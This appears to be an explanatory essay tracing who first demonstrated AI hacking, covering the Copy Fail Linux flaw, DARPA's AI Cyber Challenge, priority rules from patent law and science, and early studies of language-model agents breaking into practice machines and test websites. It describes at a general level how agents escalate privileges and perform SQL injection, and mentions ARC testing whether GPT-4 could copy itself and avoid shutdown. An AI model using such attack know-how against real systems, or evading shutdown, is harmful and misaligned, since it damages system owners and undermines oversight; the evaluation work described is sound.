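# Who first showed that AI can hack: the dates of the main demonstrations

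## The hacking tasks and the groups that test AI on them

Hacking means getting into or taking control of a computer system without permission, usually by exploiting a mistake in its software. Since 2023, many groups have tested language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on hacking tasks. These range from solving practice puzzles to finding or attacking flaws in software that people use, some already public and some unknown, and breaking into whole networks. Security companies, academics, AI developers and government institutes have each announced "firsts". Comparing these claims requires terms that distinguish finding a flaw from breaking in through it, and a flaw planted in a puzzle from one that nobody knew about.

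### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do something it should not. A well-documented recent example is Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The kernel is the core of an operating system and manages memory, files and users' permissions.

The Copy Fail flaw came from three separate changes to the Linux code, in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each unremarkable by itself, according to The Record's *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to ‘Copy Fail’ flaw*. Together they allowed anyone with an ordinary account on a machine to overwrite four bytes in the kernel's temporary memory copy of any file the user could read. Some programs run with the administrator's rights no matter who starts them, and a user who alters the memory copy of such a program can take over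 the machine. The file on disk stays the same, so security tools that check the disk don't detect the change.

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found the flaw while examining the kernel's cryptographic code with the help of Xint Code, the company's AI tool for scanning source code. Copy Fail was then a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers when someone finds or uses it. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* and UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* give the same dates for what followed. Lee reported the flaw to the Linux security team on 23 March 2026. The developers put a patch, a correction to the code, into the main version of Linux on 1 April. On 22 April the flaw received a CVE, a numbered entry with a short description in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The flaw was publicly disclosed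 on 29 April.

The disclosure came with an exploit, which is input or code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system or cause other harm. This exploit was a 732-byte Python script that worked reliably on many versions of Linux.

A patch to the main Linux source code protects users only once it reaches their machines. Most users get Linux as a "distribution", a packaged version such as Ubuntu or Debian whose maintainers send out updates. On 30 April, when the fix had existed for four weeks, CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) warned that no distribution had yet shipped it. Tenable's list for the same day did show one of six major distributions, Arch Linux, as patched, with three still patching and Debian and Amazon Linux vulnerable. On unpatched machines, Copy Fail had become a "one-day", a vulnerability that is public but not yet patched on the system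 under attack.

On 1 May, two days after Copy Fail was disclosed, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are using and gave federal agencies until 15 May to apply the fixes, The Hacker News (2026) reported. CISA published no details of the attacks, and Microsoft's researchers had so far seen only what they called preliminary testing. Some machines stay unpatched long after a flaw is disclosed. Almost two months after the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed in 2014, 3% of the top million websites that used encryption were still vulnerable, according to SecurityWeek.

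Copy Fail fitted neither word during the five weeks between Lee's report and the disclosure. The makers knew about it and the public did not, though for most of that time anyone could read the patch in the open source code. Such details matter when a language model does the hacking, because a patch or a CVE description shows roughly where to look and what kind of mistake to expect. A model given only the code has to work out both.

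### Agents, harnesses and two ways of finding flaws

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, runs them through tools and reacts to the results. Given a program to attack, an agent might read part of the source code, write a test input, run the program on it, get an error message, and write a better input. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and checks. Some groups, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), call it a scaffold. AISI is a government body that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

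The harness can change the result a good deal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of concentrated work on the harness around one leading model, including its instructions and its access to tools. This work raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself. With the institute's best harness, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the text it had needed with a plain one. These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but comparisons of "firsts" still need to account for the harness as well as the model, because two groups with the same model can get different results.

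Long before language models, engineers found flaws automatically by fuzzing, which means feeding a program very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is cheap to run at enormous scale and requires no understanding of the program. However, it can only reveal a flaw if one of the inputs triggers it and causes an effect the fuzzer can detect. Copy Fail is a logic error, and exploiting it changes a few bytes without crashing anything, so a fuzzer set up to look for crashes would probably have missed it.

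The other way is to read the code and reason about what could go wrong, as human specialists do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that Claude Opus 4.6 did this when it searched for unknown flaws. The model studied past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody had corrected, or worked through a piece of logic to find an input that would break it. Some of the projects had been through years of fuzzing, using millions of hours of processor time, and the model still found serious flaws in them, a few of them decades old. This is a developer's description of its own product, though the software's maintainers can check the flaws. An agent can also combine the two methods by forming a suspicion from the code, then running the program to test it.

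### Puzzles, practice networks and real software

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a practice hacking task in which the player finds a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Human hackers have long competed on these challenges. They work well for testing AI because the designer plants the flaw, so a solution always exists, and a computer can check the answer. AISI grades its own tasks by the experience a human would need to solve them, from novice to apprentice (less than a year) to expert (ten years or more).

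A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an AI agent can attempt a whole attack. One of AISI's ranges has nine flags that mark the stages of a single long attack, and reaching each flag takes a sequence of actions. The agent has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from its mistakes, much of which is unnecessary in a short puzzle. The network is still artificial, and its builders know that there is a way through it.

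Real software comes with no such guarantee. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, reports three sets of tests separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its 2026 assessment of an OpenAI model. The first set consists of small, well-defined tasks, and the model solved 20 of the 22 at least once. The second has attack scenarios with many stages, where the model's average success rate was 59%. The third uses current software and hardware with no planted flaw or prepared route, and the model solved 86 of 226 challenges and none in the hardest class. The sets differ in too many ways to put the three results on one scale, but someone who read only the first result would have a very different picture of the model from someone who read only the last.

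Even a test on real software can leave out protections that an attacker would normally face. In one of Irregular's cases, the model found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser and wrote an exploit that ran its own code there. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox.

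### The AI Cyber Challenge

Some tests use real programs with planted flaws, a middle ground between planted puzzles and untouched software. The largest public test of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran with a sister agency for health from 2023 to 2025. Its aim was defensive, so teams had to build systems that both find and fix flaws without human intervention.

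Wheeler (2024), in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, reported that every team in the August 2024 semifinal got the same five open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite, into which the organisers had put artificial flaws. Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final. Teams that took the prize money had to release their tools as open source, so outsiders have a chance to rerun them, which few company announcements offer.

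DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of the final, held in August 2025. The seven systems went through 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Because the organisers knew what the planted flaws were, they could measure how many the systems missed. The other 18 show that the systems can discover new flaws, but it is unknown how many more were there.

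In August 2016, DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automatic systems attacked one another and patched themselves on custom-built software. The winner, Mayhem, earned an invitation to play capture the flag against human teams (DARPA, 2016). Automated hacking is therefore older than language models, so from here on "first" means first with a language model unless stated otherwise.

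### Who announces firsts, and what they gain

Theori's announcement of Copy Fail was also an advertisement for Xint Code, the AI tool it sells. On a mailing list for open-source security, a participant who signs as sam (2026) wrote that the promotion implied the tool had done "most of the work", and that outsiders had no way of knowing whether it had. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, instead names Lee as the discoverer, "with assistance from" the tool. The flaw itself is not in dispute, but it is unclear how much the AI contributed to finding it, and Theori could gain customers if the tool gets the credit.

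Academics gain publications, and a result is less valuable to them once another group has published it. Their papers have to explain the method, so their results are easier than most to reproduce. Independent researchers gain a reputation and sometimes money, since many companies pay a "bug bounty" to whoever reports a flaw. DARPA says these bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

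AI developers use a first demonstration to sell products and to decide who gets access to a new model. On 20 February 2026, VentureBeat reported, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that reads customers' code for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic opened its Mythos model only to selected companies and vetted researchers, who were to use it to scan important software. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that more than 1,500 of the critical flaws Mythos found have been confirmed as genuine and almost 100 have been patched. Such a result is both a reason for caution and good publicity. Most of the details stay secret until the software's makers have had time to fix the flaws.

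Safety-motivated groups, meaning government institutes and nonprofits that test AI mainly to learn about its dangers, want to measure those dangers and warn people about them. AISI, for example, describes its task as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it tested more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. These groups have no security product to sell, but they do have a reason to notice danger early. Their results can also be hard to check, since AISI withholds the details of its riskiest tasks to avoid helping attackers.

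Many testers belong to more than one of these kinds. Big Sleep, whose AI agent found an unknown flaw in SQLite in 2024, is a joint project of Google Project Zero, which specializes in zero-days, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The team picked SQLite because Team Atlanta, a contestant in AIxCC, had already found a bug there (Google Project Zero, 2024). Team Atlanta, which went on to win the contest, brought together Georgia Tech, two Korean universities and Samsung's research arm. Theori took third place, seven months before it reported Copy Fail. The AI developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist team $50,000 in credits for using their models in the final round.

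Irregular is even harder to classify, because it measures how dangerous a model could be, as a government institute might, but it is a business. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it. SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* reports that the company says it already earns millions of dollars a year. Irregular's published results about OpenAI models have some value because people outside OpenAI ran the tests, but the company depends on being hired again by the firms whose models it tests.

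## What it takes to be first

Priority means having done or shown something before anyone else. A claim to priority needs an exact description of the achievement, a date, and what happened on that date. The claim "our AI was the first to hack real software" lacks all three. "Hack" could mean finding a flaw or breaking in through it, and the company might be counting from the day its model found the flaw or the day it told the press.

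### The dates of one demonstration

A demonstration on real software has at least five dates: when a group finds a flaw, when it reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, when they fix it, when the group publishes the details, and when outsiders have what they need to reproduce the result, such as the harness, the instructions and access to the model.

Some of these dates are ambiguous. An agent might print one correct warning among hundreds of false ones, and a month might pass before anyone notices which one is correct. Patent courts have dealt with a similar problem. *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)*, a chapter of the US patent office's manual for examiners, describes a case in which a test succeeded before the date that mattered, but the inventor recognised the success only afterwards. The court rejected the earlier date. By the same standard, a group finds a flaw on the day a person,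 or an automatic check in the harness, confirms the warning. The date of a fix is also ambiguous, since a patch for Copy Fail existed for four weeks before most Linux users could install it.

The date of publication often depends on when the maintainers release a fix. Under the rules in Google Project Zero (2019), the team publishes its report 30 days after a fix reaches users, provided the fix comes within 90 days. If no fix comes by then, the team publishes on day 90.

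Suppose two invented groups, Alder and Birch, each use a language model to find an unknown flaw in a different program. Both follow Project Zero's rules. Alder finds its flaw on 3 March and spends three weeks checking it before telling the program's maintainers. Birch finds its flaw a week after Alder and reports it within two days. The maintainers Alder told release a fix in a week, but those Birch told miss the deadline. Birch publishes its harness and logs together with the flaw, while Alder doesn't release its harness and logs until September.

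| Event | Alder | Birch | Who was earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 3 March | 10 March | Alder |
| Reported | 24 March | 12 March | Birch |
| Fixed | 31 March | 17 June | Alder |
| Published | 30 April | 10 June | Alder |
| Reproducible by others | 1 September | 10 June | Birch |

Alder published first only because its maintainers worked faster, which is not evidence about either group's AI. Alder also found its flaw first, but the evidence for that is in Alder's own records. Maintainers can confirm the date a flaw was reported to them, and that date doesn't depend on how fast they work, so it is usually the best one for comparing flaws in real software. The date of finding can be added where logs support it. Practice challenges have no maintainers, so the publication date may be the only one outsiders can check.

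Report dates used to stay private until the details came out. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would now name the affected product and the date of the report within about a week of filing it, and that the Big Sleep team would try the same policy. For example, an entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that Apple received a report about part of macOS on 30 October 2026 and that the deadline expires on 28 January 2027. Such an entry can't show whether an AI did the work, because it doesn't describe the flaw or how the team found it.

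### Inventing, filing and publishing

Patent law has long had to choose between dates like these, and the United States has tried two rules. Until March 2013 it gave a patent to whoever was "first to invent". According to the USPTO manual, inventing had two parts under this rule. "Conception" was forming a complete idea of the invention, and "reduction to practice" was making it work or filing an application that described it fully. The first inventor to reduce it to practice normally won. A slower rival could still win if they had the idea first and had worked on it with reasonable diligence since just before the other inventor thought of it. The rule rewarded early work, but disputes depended on notebooks and witnesses because inventors had to back up the date of an idea with other evidence.

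The alternative is "first to file". When several people make an invention independently, the right to a European patent belongs to the one who filed earliest, provided the application has been published, according to the European Patent Office's *Persons entitled to apply for and obtain a European patent*. The United States adopted a version of this rule for applications from 16 March 2013. USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Implementing the First Inventor To File Provisions* (2013) credits the change with making decisions more transparent, objective, predictable and simple. The American version protects inventors who disclose their invention publicly before they file, even if a rival discloses the same thing in between.

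Under a "first to file" rule, Birch wins by twelve days if a report to the maintainers counts as filing. Under "first to invent", Alder wins because it had a confirmed flaw a week before Birch and spent the time before its report checking the result. Patent offices must pick one winner because a patent gives its holder the right to exclude everyone else, but a historian can write that two groups did it in the same month.

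Science gives credit for publication. The sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why in "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), which begins with the long record of bitter disputes over who discovered what. He argued that scientists fight over priority because science as an institution prizes originality, and because recognition is almost the only property they can keep in a discovery. Once they publish, anyone may use what they found. Merton thought vanity a poor explanation, because modest scientists fought too, and so did colleagues with nothing to gain. On his account, credit rewards scientists for giving knowledge away, so crediting private discovery would reward them for withholding it.

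In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, the biologists Vale and Hyman turn Merton's account into two steps. The first is disclosure, which should include all the data with an interpretation, a method detailed enough to repeat, a stable place of publication and a time stamp. The second is validation, in which other scientists check the work and build on it, sometimes over years. Vale and Hyman reject a strict rule that the earliest time stamp gets all the credit. They point out that Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, but Darwin's name became attached to it because of the evidence in *On the Origin of Species*, as Wallace recognised.

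Many company announcements of AI hacking would fail the requirement to describe the method. But security researchers, unlike most biologists, have a reason to delay publishing the details, because a full account of an unpatched flaw can help attackers. A group that reports a flaw to the maintainers and then stays quiet for 90 days has still shared its discovery with the people who can fix it, which is another argument for using the date of that report.

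### The qualifiers in AI hacking claims

The other half of a priority claim is the description. Google Project Zero's 2024 claim about SQLite covered only public cases of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software, and ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports that Google acknowledged earlier AI finds of other kinds. Claims about AI hacking turn largely on six qualifiers:

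- how much a human chose or steered
- whether the model worked alone or with a fuzzer
- whether the target was real or staged
- whether the code had been released
- whether the result was a crash or an exploitable flaw
- whether the result was public or private

Humans can contribute before, during and after the model's work. They choose the program to examine, and sometimes the file or past fix where the model should start. They may correct the model when it goes wrong. Afterwards they sort real flaws from false alarms, and someone who picks one real flaw out of a thousand warnings has done much of the work of finding it. When a group says its system found a flaw "autonomously", it may mean only that nobody intervened between the first instruction and the last output.

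Credit is harder to divide when a model uses a fuzzer. The model can read the code and find the flaw itself, or it can write the small program that connects the code to the fuzzer and let the fuzzer search. In the second case, the discovery may well depend on the model, because the fuzzer would never have reached that code without the connecting program. But the model could have written that program without understanding anything about the flaw. Running the fuzzer for the same time with a connecting program written by a human would show how much the model added.

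The builders of a staged target may plant the kinds of mistake that models recognise most easily. A flaw in a development version, however, can be just as hard to find as one in a finished product, but few users have installed that version yet. Whether the code has been released therefore affects the consequences of a discovery more than the skill it requires.

A crash shows that some input makes a program fail. The flaw behind it is exploitable if an attacker can turn the failure into something useful, such as running their own code. Researchers often judge this from the source code and call a flaw "likely exploitable". A working exploit is much better evidence, but it matters which protections were in place. Irregular, for example, switched off the browser sandbox.

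A claim to be "the first public example" can be checked, because anyone who finds an earlier publication can refute it. Without the word "public", the claim also covers whatever intelligence agencies, criminals and rival companies have done in private, which no claimant can know.

### How narrower claims create new firsts

If one of these claims, A, implies another, B, the first case of A cannot be earlier than the first case of B, because every case of A is also a case of B. For example, an agent that finds an unknown exploitable flaw has also found an unknown flaw, so the first unknown flaw found by an agent must date from the same day as the first exploitable one, or earlier. The rule requires the same kind of date for both claims. Comparing the day of finding in one case with the day of publication in the other can easily get the order backwards.

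Reaching one milestone counts as reaching another only if the first requires the second, and some milestones that sound like successive steps don't require one another. An agent can write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that a human found, and it can take over a whole network using only publicly known flaws. The first AI takeover of a network could therefore, in principle, come before the first discovery of an unknown flaw by AI.

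Every qualifier that a group adds makes its claim narrower, so the narrower "first" falls on the same date or later. A group that was too late for the broad claim may still be first for a narrower one. With six optional qualifiers, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to describe what sounds like one achievement. Patent law similarly distinguishes a "genus", a general invention, from the "species" within it. According to the USPTO manual, thinking of one species may count as thinking of the genus, but the first person to think of a species isn't necessarily the first to think of the genus.

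Historians of computing have the same problem. Hsu (2016), in *The Neverending Quest for “Firsts”*, an essay for the Computer History Museum, lists several machines that could each be called the first computer, including the Harvard Mark I, the British Colossus, Konrad Zuse's Z3 and the American ENIAC. Which one was first depends on whether the machine must be, for example, electronic, programmable or general-purpose. If unbuilt designs count, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine qualifies too. According to Mike Williams, a former curator whom Hsu quotes, anything can be called a first if its description includes enough adjectives.

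The adjectives in a claim to be first can be legitimate. The historian Thomas Haigh told Hsu that he always asks whether he would still care about an event if it had been second. He cares about the nuclear simulations that ENIAC ran in 1948 because they gave Los Alamos new results and pioneered ways of programming still in use, but he would not care about a trivial test program that computes a table of squares.

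The same question works for AI hacking. The second AI system to find an exploitable flaw in released software would still matter to everyone who runs that software, so "exploitable" and "released" are meaningful qualifiers. Nobody would care about the second system to find a flaw in a database engine on a single graphics card, unless the point was the cost of the hardware. The Record reported that in 2025 Google announced another first for Big Sleep, this time for a flaw that attackers were preparing to use. That qualifier passes Haigh's test, because stopping a planned attack is useful no matter how many others have done it.

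It also matters who drew the distinction and when. Security researchers separated crashes from exploitable flaws long before language models existed. A distinction that first appears in the announcement that depends on it deserves more suspicion, but that isn't proof of bad faith. Haigh and his co-authors invented a category, the "modern code paradigm", for their own claim about ENIAC to keep the claim from going beyond the evidence. Careful groups add qualifiers for the same reason, though headline writers then remove them.

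### Establishing, confirming and extending

Establishing a result means showing it first, with enough evidence for others to judge it. Confirming it means independently showing it again. Extending it means showing a stronger result, one that implies the original but doesn't follow from it. If Birch's flaw was in unreleased code and another group's agent later finds a similar flaw in released code under the same conditions, that group has extended Birch's result. It has also confirmed the original result, because the stronger one implies it.

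When maintainers accept a report and fix the code, they confirm that the flaw was real, but they usually can't tell whether a model or a person found it, as with Copy Fail. To confirm the AI's role, outsiders need complete logs of the run or, better, to repeat the run themselves.

A group can study the original work and still confirm it independently, and it normally has to study that work to repeat it. But the original group must not choose the targets, grade the answers or be able to suppress a failure. Payment weakens independence even if the paying company does none of these things, because a tester that wants more work has a reason to please the company.

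Independent discovery is a stricter condition, because the second group must not have learned the result from the first. The USPTO manual uses "derivation" for disputes about whether one party got the invention from the other, and "priority" for disputes about who was earlier. Once a flaw is public, newer models' training data may include descriptions of it, so a model that "finds" it again may only be repeating them. A sound confirmation therefore uses the original model, or tests a newer one on flaws that became public after its training data ends.

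Coming second has more scientific value than the race to be first suggests. *eLife*'s editorial *Beyond scoops to best practices* argues that two important papers published at nearly the same time make each other more credible, and add depth because two groups rarely do exactly the same experiments. This applies strongly to AI agents because their results vary from run to run, so a single success could be one lucky attempt among hundreds of unreported failures.

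### Three hard cases

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to find an unknown flaw in January 2024 and tells nobody. A university does the same that October and publishes, and in 2026 the agency releases its records. If the records are genuine, the agency found a flaw first, and January is the date to use for when AI became capable of this. But the university established the result, because until October nobody outside the agency could judge it. The old American patent rule was similar, in that an inventor who was first but concealed the invention was legally treated as the later one. Courts decided case by case how long a delay was too long, and one found four years between completing an invention and filing for a patent to be unreasonable on its face. A delay of a few months while maintainers prepare a fix is easier to defend.

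The agency could have protected its claim without revealing the flaw. Merton describes how Galileo and others announced discoveries as anagrams, which established the date while hiding the content. Today a group can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document, and release the document later so that anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that the document existed when the hash was published, but not that an AI produced its contents.

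In the second case, a company announces in March that its model has found forty unknown flaws. The maintainers fix all forty, but the company won't reveal its harness, the number of failed attempts or how much its staff helped. In September a university publishes a smaller result with its code and full logs. The company has established that the flaws exist but has only asserted that a model can find them. The university's result establishes that a model can find such flaws with the amount of human help shown in the logs.

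The company can still strengthen its claim by letting outsiders run the March version of its system on fresh targets, if it has kept that version unchanged. According to the USPTO manual, later tests can also help show what an earlier invention was in a patent dispute, though they can't show that its inventor understood it at the time. A successful rerun would make the March claim much more believable, but the method would be reproducible only from the day others could use it.

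In the third case, a government institute builds a cyber range that every model fails for a year, until a company releases one that passes. Credit for showing that AI can do this goes to whoever ran the test. The institute gets the credit if it tested the model on its own initiative. If the company ran the model on a public copy of the range, the credit is the company's, and the institute can confirm the result by repeating the run.

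It is less clear who should get the credit if the company sends its model to the institute for testing. Under patent law, an inventor can benefit from someone else's recognition that an invention works if the inventor had the idea, expected it to work for a particular purpose, and submitted it to be tested for that purpose. In a case involving the biotechnology company Genentech, a tester hired to check yeast samples for a certain protein noticed that the protein promoted growth. The court gave the inventor no credit for this observation because the inventor had not submitted the samples to be tested for that property and the tester never passed the observation on. By analogy, a company that submits its model for a test of network attacks can share the credit if the model passes. If the company asked only for a safety check of the model's answers, and the institute decided to try the range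 as well, the discovery is the institute's, even though the company built the model.

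## Solving practice challenges and hacking test websites

The easiest milestone is for a language model, acting in a loop, to break into a system built to be hacked. The loop has to run without a person typing in the model's commands or telling it the results. Breaking in means using a weakness to get something the system should have withheld, such as private data, a flag or administrator rights.

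A chatbot that tells a human what to type doesn't meet this definition, even if every suggestion is right. An agent that finds a flag by searching a text file doesn't meet it either, and many beginners' CTF challenges require nothing harder. The dates compared here are publication dates.

### The first agents

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outside security experts test whether it could find and exploit software flaws. The results are in the system card, the part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that summarizes the model's risks. GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the source code fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but it was poor at building exploits for them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no improvement on existing tools for exploiting flaws.

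OpenAI also gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. ARC did put the model in a loop, using a program that ran its code and returned the results. But ARC tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money, copy itself to other servers and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at this. One task was a phishing attack, which deceives a person instead of exploiting a flaw in software. ARC therefore had the kind of harness needed for this milestone by March 2023, but used it to study another danger.

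*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), released in June 2023, was the earliest of these works to meet the definition. It presented a framework for testing whether models write better code when they can run it and see the result. Most of the tests involved database queries and file commands, but the researchers added four easy challenges from picoCTF, a hacking contest for high-school students, to show what else the framework could do. In their worked example, GPT-4 attempts a challenge in "binary exploitation", an attack on a compiled program. It reacts to the output of each command and then submits a flag.

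This dates the Princeton team's demonstration to June 2023, but the evidence is limited. The team showed one example from a set it called a "toy dataset" and gave no success rate.

### Happe and Cito's test machine

Two months later, *Getting pwn'd by AI* (Happe and Cito, 2023) described a much clearer break-in. Later researchers have disagreed about whether the model acted by itself. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024), a study of flaws already public, classed the earlier work as "human uplift", meaning that a person uses the model as a chatbot for help.

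The original paper describes two experiments, and the label fits only the first. In it, Happe and Cito asked AI tools for attack plans, as a penetration tester might. Organisations pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. One tool planned an attack on a real company that had consented, and identified employees who might fall for phishing.

For the second experiment, the two researchers wrote a script that logged in to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine as an ordinary user. The script prompted GPT-3.5 to imagine being that user and wanting to become "root", the administrator. It then repeatedly ran the model's command, showed the model the output and requested the next command. After each command, it also had the model list any weaknesses visible in the output, with an example of how to exploit each one.

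The model routinely gained root on the Linux machine. Usually it listed the programs the user could run with an administrator's rights, then used one to open an administrator's command line. Happe and Cito's script executed the attacks automatically, in a feedback loop between the model and the machine. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), which appeared two months before the "human uplift" label, also describes this experiment as an automated agent.

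The label probably comes from how Happe and Cito presented their work. They called the AI a "sparring partner" for human testers and saw ethical advantages in keeping a human involved. They hoped people would use such models that way, but the second experiment didn't work like that.

The demonstration was also limited because the model began with a login, so it had to become an administrator but didn't have to break in from outside. (Copy Fail allows the same kind of attack.) The successful attacks mostly used mistakes in how the machine was set up, such as overly broad permissions, and the model failed to follow up leads that needed several steps. Happe and Cito ran the script tens of times but didn't report how often it succeeded, though they published the code, so others could measure the success rate.

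In August 2023, Happe and Cito extended the June result from one puzzle to control of a whole machine. If a single practice program is too small to count as a "system", the milestone is theirs instead.

### PentestGPT and a hundred puzzles

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), first published in the same month, used more varied targets. It took 13 practice machines from two training sites and divided the attacks into 182 steps. However, experienced penetration testers had to type in whatever the model recommended and report what happened. GPT-4 completed five of the 13 machines, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty.

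The testers had to carry out the model's commands even when they saw a clear error, so that the results would reflect the model's judgement and not their own. This was a sensible way to study the model before a suitable harness existed. But the testers did fix commands written for the wrong version of a tool, and they used their own expertise to operate graphical programs.

The models failed most often because they lost track of what they had already learned. The team's tool, PentestGPT, therefore divides the work among three sessions with a model. One keeps a tree of finished and unfinished tasks, another turns the next task into exact commands, and the third summarizes the output. A later revision of the paper reports that the tool solved four of ten machines on the HackTheBox training site, for $131.50 in OpenAI fees, and came 24th of 248 teams in a CTF contest.

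People still sometimes did more than type. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) reports that in one demonstration, PentestGPT's author worked out without the model's help that a firewall was making a tool fail. PentestGPT was good evidence that models had learned how to hack, but it did not reach the milestone.

Later in 2023 the Princeton team expanded its four puzzles into InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 picoCTF challenges. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten turns at each challenge, with software running its commands. It solved 40, half of which were "general skills" tasks. One of these only required finding the flag with a standard search command. GPT-4 solved both web-exploitation challenges but none of the four in binary exploitation, the category of the team's successful June example. The June success may have been a lucky run, or the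 team may have classified that challenge differently the second time.

GPT-4 solved no challenges after its fourth turn. If its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes. The team also tried GPT-3.5 but could not get it to write commands consistently in a form the harness could run. A model from the same family had already taken over Happe and Cito's machine, so a failure in one harness does not necessarily show a limit of the model.

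### The test websites

In February 2024, two months before the one-day study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues) tested models equipped with a web browser, a command line and six public documents about web hacking. The researchers built test websites with 15 vulnerabilities and told the agent to hack each site, but not which flaw to look for. An attempt succeeded if the agent reached a set goal, such as stealing private data, within ten minutes.

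GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, and 42.7% of all its attempts succeeded. Several flaws allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the website passes them to its database. One such attack took 38 actions, because the agent had to work out the structure of the database before it could extract anything. GPT-3.5 exploited only one flaw, and eight open-source models exploited none. When the researchers removed the documents and the detailed instructions, the share of flaws GPT-4 exploited within five attempts fell from 73% to 13%.

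They also sent the agent to about 50 real websites that looked old and badly maintained. It found one flaw, which could have let an attacker run a script in other visitors' browsers. The researchers reported no concrete harm from it, because the site held no personal information. Oddly, they still conclude by calling their results the first examples of concrete harm from leading models.

Fang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work that "systematically studies" autonomous hacking by language-model agents. They cited neither InterCode nor Happe and Cito. Deng and colleagues called theirs the first systematic and quantitative study of automated penetration testing with language models, and the Princeton team claimed the first investigation to cover a comprehensive range of CTF skills. These claims are compatible only because each is qualified differently. Fang and colleagues'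 February paper seems to be the first of these to test an agent on complete websites.

Outsiders could not easily repeat the result because the researchers withheld their instructions, the names of the documents and other details to avoid helping attackers. They offered these details to other researchers on request. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, paid for part of the work.

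### Companies, institutes and Palisade

Academics showed that AI agents could solve practice challenges before AI developers and safety institutes published their own results. Those later results confirmed or extended the academic findings.

In March 2024 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong and colleagues, whose tests included InterCode-CTF. Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 challenges, according to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, by Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024). This was confirmation from a separate team using a different model. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) similarly found that models solved entry-level challenges but struggled when they had to explore and plan for longer. That passage can't support a 2023 date, because it covers Gemini Advanced, which launched in February 2024, and so was probably added after the report's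 first version.

Meta's earlier *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (December 2023) tests how often models write insecure code, which they did 30% of the time on average, and whether they comply with requests to help in attacks. Neither test requires a model to break into anything. *CyberSecEval 2* (April 2024) added challenges in which the system has to find and exploit a flaw from start to finish.

Models did badly on these challenges at first. In June 2024 Google Project Zero announced Project Naptime, a harness for this kind of work. Turtayev and colleagues report that scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, where a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold, and from 24% to 76% on harder memory errors. With Naptime, models could solve challenges involving kinds of flaws that matter a great deal in real software. The results also showed that Meta's low scores had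 come largely from how Meta ran the tests.

AISI began testing models in 2023 but published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, according to its list of publications. Even if its private tests succeeded earlier, outsiders had no evidence of that until then. AISI later said that the best models of that period could barely complete beginners' tasks, which fits what academics had already found. Its early results are best counted as confirmation of those findings, valuable because no developer ran the tests.

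Two harder sets of challenges followed in August 2024. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) used 40 tasks from professional CTF competitions. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, published a benchmark of web-hacking challenges and reported that its system solved 85% of them, matching the best human tester it had hired. XBOW's benchmark extended the February work on test websites to a larger set, though the company was testing its own product.

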